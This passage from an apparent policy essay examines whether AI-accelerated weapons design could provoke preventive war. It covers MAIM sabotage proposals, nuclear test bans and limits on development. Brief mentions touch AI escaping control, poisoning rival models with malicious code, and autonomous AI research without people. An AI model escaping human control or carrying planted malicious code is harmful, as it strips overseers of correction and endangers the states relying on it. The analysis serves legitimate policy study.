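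*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. It considers one state that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the other state can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. The weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but it has a much stronger incentive to attack if they arrive abruptly and bring a decisive advantage.

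Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, such as hacking. This is probably the best description of how AI would affect weapons, with most hardware improving gradually and software occasionally bringing a sudden gain. A rival could tolerate the gradual improvements but still panic over a sudden gain that seemed to threaten its missile submarines.

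However, faster weapons development does not by itself shift power. If both states design weapons five times faster, *p* and *q* may hardly differ. The formula also assumes that the shift is permanent. A state that expects to copy or counter the new weapon in a year or two loses much less by waiting, and Pruet and colleagues note that a government's belief that it has time to respond is itself stabilising.

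### Programmes that rivals cannot see

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argued that power shifts usually result from a state's decision to develop a weapon. If a rival could see that decision and would attack because of it, the state would do better not to start, and there would be no war. Preventive war therefore becomes likely only when a state might manage to develop the weapon in secret. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

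Even a sensible government could make such mistakes. Suppose a rival's finished weapon would do a state ten times as much harm as launching a preventive attack that was certain to work. The attack would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of a secret programme was above 10 per cent. If the chance was exactly 10 per cent, nine out of ten attacks would hit a state that had no programme.

### Three decisions about attacking first

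American officials seriously discussed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union after its first atomic test in 1949. NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, considered the idea and rejected it. It argued that an atomic attack was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender, that the Soviet army would probably overrun much of Europe and Asia in response, and that many Americans would find such a war repugnant. That August, the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the administration disowned the remark. Days later, the Air Force suspended a general, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

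The idea of preventive war persisted after the Truman administration. In September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether the United States might have a duty to future generations to start a war at the most favourable moment. Official policy ruled out preventive war by the end of 1954. Hendrycks and colleagues write that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, although scholars still disagree about whether he wanted an attack or only the threat of one.

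According to the formula, the United States had a strong motive to attack the Soviet Union, because it would soon be unable to do so without suffering atomic retaliation. It held back partly because the Soviet army could already do serious harm in response.

The second case is China, which William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy was very worried about a Chinese bomb. In July 1963, he told the diplomat Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The US military studied options including air strikes and sabotage.

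A State Department study then argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack, and that the United States might not know where all the important facilities were. On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. American intelligence had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Bombing the suspected plutonium plant might therefore have risked a war without stopping the test.

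Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear program on 7 June 1981. Its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israeli leaders believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Supporters of the raid argue that it kept Saddam Hussein from having nuclear weapons when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes this in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed an attempt. Iraq's nuclear weapons effort was hesitant and disorganised before the raid, but afterwards Saddam started a larger, secret programme based on enriching uranium. If she is right, the raid made Iraq's programme harder to monitor. Both accounts could be partly true, because the raid may have closed one route to the bomb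 while making Iraq more determined to find another.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Soviet and Chinese cases as evidence that fear of a rising rival leads governments to consider extreme measures. It does, but in both cases the fearful government decided against them. Iraq, the only one of the three targets to be attacked, was also the only one with neither nuclear weapons nor an army that could overrun the attacker's allies. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that the target's ability to retaliate matters more than how alarming its programme is.

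### Sabotage as a substitute for war

MAIM is a proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which would let them stop a rival without going to war. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival built an AI system that could dominate it, or that might escape everyone's control.

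"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating measures a state could take to stop a rival's AI development. The mildest is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of an AI model. The paper compares this sabotage with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the data centre, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

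*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI project would work because large projects are hard to protect. Existing defences cannot protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual. To keep sabotage from turning into war, the paper recommends that states explain in advance what they would do, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

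Supporters of MAIM often call such sabotage pre-emptive, but most of it would be preventive.

### Would anyone know when to act?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. A missile launch is unmistakable and early-warning systems can detect it, but an AI project advances in small steps, and a rival may not be able to tell from outside how dangerous it has become. The leading state could exploit this by never taking a step large enough to justify an attack.

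They also think the threat of sabotage may not be believable, because the saboteur would have to fear retaliation. In 2018, the US government said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Missile strikes would be riskier still. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear in flight. American commanders might mistake a strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war.

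Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised several of these objections first in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that threatening to destroy a rival's AI programme gives the rival little reason to stop, since it would lose the programme either way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Because neither would know when the critical moment had come, each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

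Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because sabotage would work by disabling the project, so the saboteur would not need to survive a first strike or even identify itself. Even if a rival kept going, they argue, the threat would force it to spend time and money on protection and might steer it away from the most dangerous methods.

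They propose fully autonomous AI research as a threshold, meaning that a very large number of AI systems develop the next generation without people. They expect this research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give a rival time to respond. They add that a threshold can be useful without being exact. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid.

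A blackout is a poor comparison, though, because AI research has no equivalent event that everyone would notice. A foreign government could not easily say whether the 46 per cent success rate that OpenAI estimated for its agents on research tasks of a few hours had crossed a red line, or how it would respond to a rate of 60 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that early, mild sabotage can show a rival where the limits are, provided the rival detects it and recognises it as a warning.

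Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives rough personal estimates of their likelihood:

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down instead of risking world war | 60% |

Multiplying Delaney's estimates for the premises gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM happens as Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The same estimates imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China sabotages the American programme and the United States does not back down. This outcome is the most likely to lead to war, though it would not necessarily do so. The estimates are guesses about governments that have never faced such a choice. Delaney also notes that the premises affect each other, since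 China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

### A weapons laboratory as a target

MAIM is a plan for stopping large AI projects, but a weapons design effort would usually be harder to detect. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat, while design work like URSA's needs only modest computing power. Pruet and colleagues warn that an advance made in a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to detect from outside.

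Foreign intelligence services know where the main weapons laboratories are, but they can infer little from the locations about the work done there. Staff might use the same computer on the same day to check an old warhead for cracks and to design a new one.

A rival can see a weapons program more easily once testing and manufacturing begin, and faster design does not shorten those stages. Suppose a missile needs three years of hidden design and then six years of visible testing and production. If AI makes the design ten times faster, the missile arrives 2.7 years sooner, but the rival still has six years between the first visible test and deployment. This is reassuring about missiles and interceptors, but not about software that finds submarines in existing sensor data, because that might never need a visible test.

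Weapons design is also harder to stop than AI training. Missiles that destroy a large data centre could set back a training run by months or years, because the chips are costly to replace. But engineers can copy weapons design files to another site and continue on a much smaller computer. Bombing the laboratory that designs and maintains a country's nuclear weapons would also be extremely dangerous, because it could look like the start of an attack on the weapons themselves.

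Hacking is more plausible. Stuxnet reached Iranian equipment that had no internet connection, so a laboratory's isolated network is not perfectly safe. Hackers might alter a surrogate model so that it slightly understated the heat on a nose cone. Ground tests would probably expose the error, but the engineers would then have to ask what else was wrong. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in American AI models, or merely claim to have done so, to make the United States distrust them. This tactic might work especially well against weapons laboratories because they cannot use a tool they do not trust.

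A rival could instead attack the companies that train the models. This would slow future improvements, but weapons laboratories could keep using the models they already had, or run open-weight ones. The main effect on weapons design might not appear for years, while the attack would immediately disrupt services that ordinary people and businesses use.

Until testing or production begins, a weapons design effort is generally harder to detect and sabotage than a large training run. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a state that expects to hide its work has less reason to hold back, and its rivals have more reason to suspect work that may not exist.

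### Reasons to doubt that anyone would attack

The most recent assessment, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026), is also fairly sceptical that fear of a rival's AI would lead to preventive war. It treats war as one of three dangers of the race, along with being overtaken by a rival and losing control of AI, but gives several reasons for doubt. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

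These reasons apply unevenly to weapons design. Officials who dismiss superintelligence will still take a new missile seriously, and nobody thinks designing one is harmless. But nuclear powers have designed weapons for decades without attacking each other's laboratories, so attacking a rival because AI had sped up its design work would break with long-established practice. The danger of nuclear retaliation applies fully whether the target is developing superintelligence or weapons.

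Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. An attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at explosive speed. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war that neither side would have started over AI alone.

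They add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win. Such a war would result from poor information rather than Powell's commitment problem, so better intelligence could help prevent it.

RAND researchers have reached different conclusions about how leaders' beliefs affect the danger. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and that leaders will notice this and stay calm. He sees little sign so far that officials in either the United States or China expect a sudden moment of defeat. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that would make such an attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI summarizes RAND's answer to whether the race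 makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". It draws the uncomfortable conclusion that explaining AI's potential to leaders might make them more likely to attack.

The same problem affects claims about weapons, because a rival that believes the US Department of Energy's promise of faster development must also expect power to shift faster.

### Can the leading state make a believable promise?

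If the commitment problem leads to war, the leading state could try to solve it by making a promise it would have to keep. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is hopeless because an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways to make such a promise believable. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten other states' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so.

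A state usually shows good intentions by making a sacrifice that a state with bad intentions would refuse to make. This fails if the state makes the whole sacrifice in advance. Suppose the United States scrapped 100 missiles to reassure China. An American government that secretly planned to dominate China would scrap them too, because it would have even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it was ready.

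A better promise carries a penalty only if the United States breaks it. The penalty could be a loss of reputation, but a state that dominated the world might not care what others thought. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips, as a kind of deposit, in a country it did not control. It would use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it attacked anyone. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which might be enormous, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back.

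Intentions can also change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may think differently once domination is possible. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. It makes promises about weapons particularly unreliable because a weapon usually stays in service much longer than the government that ordered it.

A stronger option is to make aggression technically impossible. The United States could build AI models that refuse to design weapons capable of disarming a rival, or it could build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably, and other states would have to be sure that no secret model existed without the restriction. Ordinary scientific research could also produce something useful for a first strike. A weapons laboratory would have much less reason to have a model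 that refused to design such weapons.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined danger is 10 per cent. If China would attack only when the danger exceeded 8 per cent, the United States could prevent the attack without convincing China completely. Lowering China's estimate that it would use the advantage this way from 40 to 30 per cent would reduce the combined danger to 7.5 per cent. An American promise not to do so might also need to last only until China caught up.

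Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and make such attacks less useful by hiding, dispersing and protecting their equipment. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience as a way to deter conflict. Resilience would reduce the temptation to strike, much as missile submarines do. But it would also make each country's work harder to observe, which could feed the suspicion that Debs and Monteiro consider dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want AI projects to be visible and easy to disable.

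The proposal most relevant to weapons development concerns Special Access Programs, which the Pentagon uses for its most secret projects. The defense secretary can limit reporting on some of these programs to a handful of senior members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exception for AI-derived weapons and declaring that the United States would use them only in response to aggression. Foreign governments would still be unable to inspect anything, but more Americans could object if a president planned to break the promise. Rivals would also learn that the United States expected to have such weapons, which Patell and Guest acknowledge could intensify the competition or even provoke a preventive attack.

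## Whether test bans and limits on development could slow accelerated design

A promise not to use a weapon is hard to believe once a state has it. Supporters of limits on development want to act before the weapon exists, when no armed service depends on it and neither side has a lead to give up. Their case fits AI-accelerated design well because, however quickly engineers design a missile or a warhead, they normally want to fly it or set it off before they trust it. Computers cannot replace these tests, and other countries can often detect them. A test ban might therefore slow the development of new weapons even if governments can't see into each other's laboratories.

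The argument that test bans can slow weapons design was first made about nuclear warheads. The Arms Control Association (2025), a Washington group that supports such limits, argues that without explosive tests a country "cannot confidently develop more advanced types of nuclear warheads". If so, a laboratory could use AI to produce many new warhead designs quickly but could not rely on any of them without testing.

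### Three test bans

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground explosions that keep their radioactive debris within the testing country's borders, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. The treaty reduced fallout but barely slowed development, since both countries moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before.

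The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Designers worked around this limit too. The American W88 warhead, which entered service at the end of the 1980s, has a yield of more than 400 kilotons. Its designers could test it only at reduced yield and had to calculate how it would perform at full yield.

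The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, explains that the treaty's negotiators understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. Laboratories may still do subcritical experiments, which use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting such a reaction.

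The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so. They include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most states still behave as if the treaty were in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors compliance, counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty and fewer than a dozen announced weapon tests in the thirty years since (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026).

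### How outsiders detect an explosion

The organisation's more than 300 monitoring facilities record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and tends to produce strong compressional waves, whereas an earthquake makes rock slide sideways and usually produces stronger shear waves. Floyd says the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, 2 to 3 per cent of the yield of the bombs dropped on Japan. Near a known test site, analysts can compare a new signal with records of old explosions, which may let them detect explosions of a few tons or less, according to a Livermore report cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

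Measuring an explosion's yield is harder than detecting the explosion. Arguments over whether the Soviet Union was cheating held up the 1974 treaty in the US Senate for years, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* Much of the trouble arose because the hard rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. By standard formulas for the two sites, a legal 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, which in Nevada would indicate roughly 470 kilotons. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site from close by, and the treaty entered into force two years later.

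A state can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies study that found the best decoupling on record, in salt, made a test look 70 times smaller than it was. In rock, the factor would be 20 to 40.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's head of arms control, accused China of using decoupling to hide a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Floyd's network had recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart that day, but Floyd said they were far too small to identify from its data alone. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge, and China called it groundless.

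American officials put the alleged explosion at 10 tons, according to *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026). If that is the apparent yield of a blast muffled by a cavity in rock, the true yield would have been 200 to 400 tons. The National Academies judged that tests below 100 tons help mainly with safety and simple fission bombs, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a state improve implosion designs and prove compact weapons. A state could therefore learn something useful from a hidden test, although it could not be sure beforehand how well the cavity would muffle the blast. It could not hide a full-yield test of a modern thermonuclear warhead.

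### How simulation replaced explosions

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, argues that the country lost less by ending tests than people assume, because tests never proved statistically that a warhead would work. A laboratory would need 59 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that a design works at least 95 per cent of the time, and no warhead came close to that number.

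Miller, a former director of Livermore, says confidence in nuclear weapons has always rested on expert judgement. The experts relied on simulations, non-nuclear experiments, generous margins against failure, review by other specialists and comparison with earlier nuclear tests. They continued to use this method after 1992, but without new nuclear tests.

The old tests became more useful as computers improved. Designers once had to adjust their simulations separately for different tests, even within one family of warheads. Miller reports that supercomputers are now ten million times as capable, and that one simulation can often match the tests of a broad category of warheads without much adjustment. For decades, simulations of past tests seemed to show energy disappearing, which is physically impossible, until work under stockpile stewardship solved the problem. However, no single simulation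 method can yet reproduce the results of all the tests.

Miller warned Congress in 1992 against further limits on testing but now thinks test explosions are unnecessary. This change of mind gives Miller's judgement some weight, though Miller helped create the programme, and most of the evidence for its success is secret.

### Does better simulation weaken the ban?

Miller cautions that stewardship works only while changes to a warhead are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base". Surrogate models have a similar limit. Under the ban, AI can therefore search much faster among designs close to those already tested, but there is little data for checking its results on designs that differ more.

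The laboratories still work inside that boundary. Livermore's W87-1 will be the first modern warhead made entirely of new parts, with the first unit due in fiscal 2033, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Science & Technology on a Mission* (2026). Miller says the designs now under consideration differ in some details from tested ones but stay within a well-tested "design space".

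However, the amount weapons scientists can learn without nuclear tests can grow. Livermore's fusion laser, which first ignited fuel in December 2022, lets them study materials at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. AI might also help them learn more from old test records. Physics Today's *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship’s science diminish global security?* says the US stewardship programme already yields information comparable to that from testing, and asks whether this encourages other countries to respond. A rival might reasonably see stewardship as a way to develop weapons without nuclear tests.

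The ban also affects countries unequally. The United States has far more test data than China, and it probably learned more from each test than the Soviet Union did. CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?* describes a Soviet test shaft about three feet wide, while American shafts were usually eight to ten feet wide and held more instruments. If AI makes old test data more valuable, it increases the American advantage under a ban and gives China more reason to want to test. Rusten already thinks China has the most to gain from a return to testing, but considers it extremely unlikely that China would be the first to resume.

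Analysts disagree about how much the test ban slows weapons development. Mark Schneider, whose case for resuming tests Miller set out to rebut, believes testing would let the United States develop new weapons in a fraction of the time. Schneider and the Arms Control Association want opposite policies, but both think the ban slows development. Miller instead blames the factories and a cautious, fragmented bureaucracy. In 1974, Miller took over the design of part of the B77 bomb after it performed badly in a test. Miller's group designed, built and tested a replacement at nearly full yield in about four months.

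Miller tells the story to show what good organisation can do, but it also supports Schneider. The test showed within months whether a completely new design worked, and without it reviewers could have argued for years. The ban probably delays the refurbishment of a familiar warhead only a little, but the development of a new one a great deal. Resuming tests would also be expensive. The 1985 testing budget equals about $1.65 billion today, half of what NNSA now spends on research, testing and engineering.

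### How much confidence an untested design could earn

The United States used the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design. Its designers trusted it because it used a simple mechanism, a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another. Small design errors are much more likely to make a modern thermonuclear warhead fail, and AI could make an untested one harder to trust even if the simulations are good.

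Choosing the best-scoring of many simulated designs tends to favour one whose performance the simulation overestimates. Suppose all the designs are equally good, and the errors in their simulated yields are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If a team simulates ten designs, the winner will look about 8 per cent better than it is, on average. If AI simulates a thousand, the figure rises to about 16 per cent. Searching more designs therefore calls for larger margins or a separate way to check the result. Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories even without AI.

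How confident a state must be that an untested warhead will work depends on the warhead's purpose. A rival facing 100 new warheads, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, would still be deterred from attacking. But a disarming attack must destroy nearly all of the rival's missiles, and aiming two of these warheads at each missile would raise the chance of success only to 96 per cent per target, even if failures were independent. A test ban therefore restricts new warheads more as first-strike weapons than as deterrents, which supporters of strategic stability would want.

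A nuclear test ban would not stop an attacker from putting an old, tested warhead on a more accurate missile. The sensors and software that would find the targets need no nuclear tests either.

### What "develop" meant in the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, tried to stop some weapons before they were deployed. In Article V, each side agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty did not define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the ban did not cover work done before a component left the laboratory for field testing, because neither side could observe the other's work until then.

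The meaning of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits on development and testing became important after President Reagan proposed a missile defence in 1983 that might use lasers in space. In 1985, his administration announced a broader reading, under which the United States and the Soviet Union could develop and test, but not deploy, defences based on physical principles that were new since 1972. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating record and rejected this reading, and Congress restricted funding to tests that fitted the older one.

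At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement that might have eliminated most of the two countries' nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration returned to the older, stricter reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

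Smith's line was practical because it was based on what satellites could see, but such a limit is weaker when AI speeds up design. In 1972, engineers had to build and test things outdoors fairly early to learn whether they worked. The more they can learn by simulation, the closer a weapon is to being finished when it first leaves the laboratory, and the less a ban on field testing prevents. The dispute over new physical principles could also recur, since AI might well find a way to build something a treaty's drafters had not imagined.

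### The missed chance to stop multiple-warhead missiles

A missile that carries several warheads, each aimed at a different target, can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which makes striking first more attractive. The United States first flew such missiles in August 1968 and put them into service in June 1970. Between those dates, Senator Edward Brooke and others campaigned for a halt to the flight tests, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend them.

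A flight-test ban would have been fairly easy to verify. Radars and ships can detect warheads separating in flight, whereas a missile in its silo looks the same from outside whether it carries one warhead or several. The ban failed because the two sides were at different stages of development. In the arms talks that spring, the United States proposed banning testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory. This would have stopped the Soviet Union before its first test, when the Americans had almost finished. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither side accepted the other's offer, and Soviet multiple-warhead missiles followed in the mid-1970s.

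The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, counted every missile of a given type as carrying multiple warheads if either side had ever flight-tested that type with them. The rule could not undo what a side had learned from its tests, but it removed the need to look inside each missile.

Negotiators had 22 months between the missile's first flight and its deployment. The formal CTBT negotiations took about 32 months. If simulation had halved the number of flights the missile needed, and the time along with it, negotiators would have had only 11 months. Fujimoto and Benz cite a similar warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI may advance while diplomats are still negotiating.

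One answer is to agree on limits before anyone knows which weapon they will stop. For example, two states could each limit themselves to ten test flights a year of new types of missile. If a new missile needs 20 flights, testing takes at least two years, however quickly AI designs it. But if AI improves simulation enough to reduce that to five flights, testing could take as little as six months without either state breaking the limit.

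### The order to resume nuclear testing

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced an order to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, but these were not nuclear explosions. When a journalist asked whether the order meant underground explosions, Trump replied, "I am not going to say" (Bruneau, 2025, *Trump's nuclear testing order risks expanded arms race*). Within days the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said it did not.

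Other governments had to plan for either meaning. President Putin told the Russian military to prepare options for testing, while his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did. China urged the United States to keep to its testing moratorium. That month, the United States voted for the first time against an annual United Nations resolution supporting the CTBT, and was the only country to vote against it.

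American officials have since mostly played down the idea of explosive testing. Salem (2026, *Wright*) reports that in May Wright again saw no need for explosive tests, but that he and Williams, the head of NNSA, acknowledged that the president could order one anyway. Kimball describes an internal NNSA planning document that sets a goal of carrying out the president's directive by the end of 2028 but does not specify the kind of test. Members of Congress have introduced bills to prohibit explosive tests, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States has announced no nuclear explosion since the order.

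If the president ordered a nuclear test, NNSA would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a normal underground test, but only six to ten for a simple one, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). A simple test would send a political signal but teach designers little. A long series of well-instrumented tests would matter much more for AI-aided design, because it would supply data on designs outside the range already tested. Other countries would probably collect such data too.

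On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Better detection should make it harder to cheat on a test ban, but explosions at a nuclear test site can also look suspicious. Russia had already raised questions about similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024. Doreen Horschig, an analyst quoted by Bruneau, thinks that no major power wants to test, and that the danger is that each prepares to because it believes another is preparing.

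Rusten suggests that governments place neutron detectors beside each other's subcritical experiments to show whether a chain reaction sustained itself. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, made a similar proposal in 2023. The detectors would pick up very small explosions that seismometers miss, and using them would not require the CTBT to be in force.

### Arms control after New START

New START, which expired in February 2026, never restricted weapons design. It provided for inspections and the exchange of data from some missile flights, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Trump rejected a Russian offer to keep to the limits for another year and called for a better treaty. The Russian foreign minister then said Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did. An American official denied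 knowing of any such agreement.

The administration wants the next treaty to cover Russia's new types of weapon and China's growing arsenal. China has refused three-way talks and wants the two larger nuclear powers to reduce their forces first. In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and that China had raised the idea. *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты* (Feshchuk, 2026) reported that a Chinese spokeswoman denied any such discussions.

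Official commitments on military AI are mostly about its use. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* lists similar Chinese and British statements. None of these would stop a laboratory from using AI to design a warhead.

Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work out how to verify limits on AI systems, but suggest that it may be too early for treaties and that governments could start by being open about military AI research. As an example of verification with a physical object, they cite a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but no instrument can do the same for design work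 on a computer.

States might accept a limit they can only partly verify if they prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to develop AGI is generally not in a state's interest, though it may be if the rival is certain to race. The same reasoning can apply to weapons design. For example, a state might value mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. It should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 4 and mutual restraint only 3, it would race however much it trusted its rival. Verification can give the state enough trust to hold back in the first case, but in the second it helps only if cheating also brings a penalty.

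### Which limits could reach a computer

Each of the main options depends on something an outsider could observe:

| Limit | What others could observe | Effect on AI-aided design |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nuclear explosions | All but very small or muffled explosions | Keeps trusted warheads close to old ones |
| Ban or quota on missile flights | Launches and separating warheads | Slows new missiles, but less as simulation improves |
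| Cap on production | Large factories and launch sites | Leaves design free but limits how many weapons result |
| Cap on large AI data centres | Electricity use and heat | Could slow new AI models, but not laboratories using existing ones |
| Ban on designing a type of weapon | Almost nothing without access to laboratories | Strong on paper, but easy to evade |

The first three measures would work best together. A test ban makes radically new warheads hard to trust, a flight quota delays the missiles that would carry them, and a production cap gives rivals time to respond to any weapons that are still developed. None requires inspecting computers. They also become more useful as AI shortens design, because building and testing then make up a larger share of the development cycle.

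Test bans and limits on development would be least effective against software that finds submarines or mobile launchers in data from existing sensors, because a state could test it secretly on old recordings. A treaty might instead restrict the ships and aircraft needed to act on what the software finds. During the Cold War, some arms controllers proposed keeping submarine-hunting forces out of the waters where the other side's missile submarines patrolled. Such a rule would be partly verifiable because surface ships and aircraft are visible, but attack submarines are built to avoid detection.
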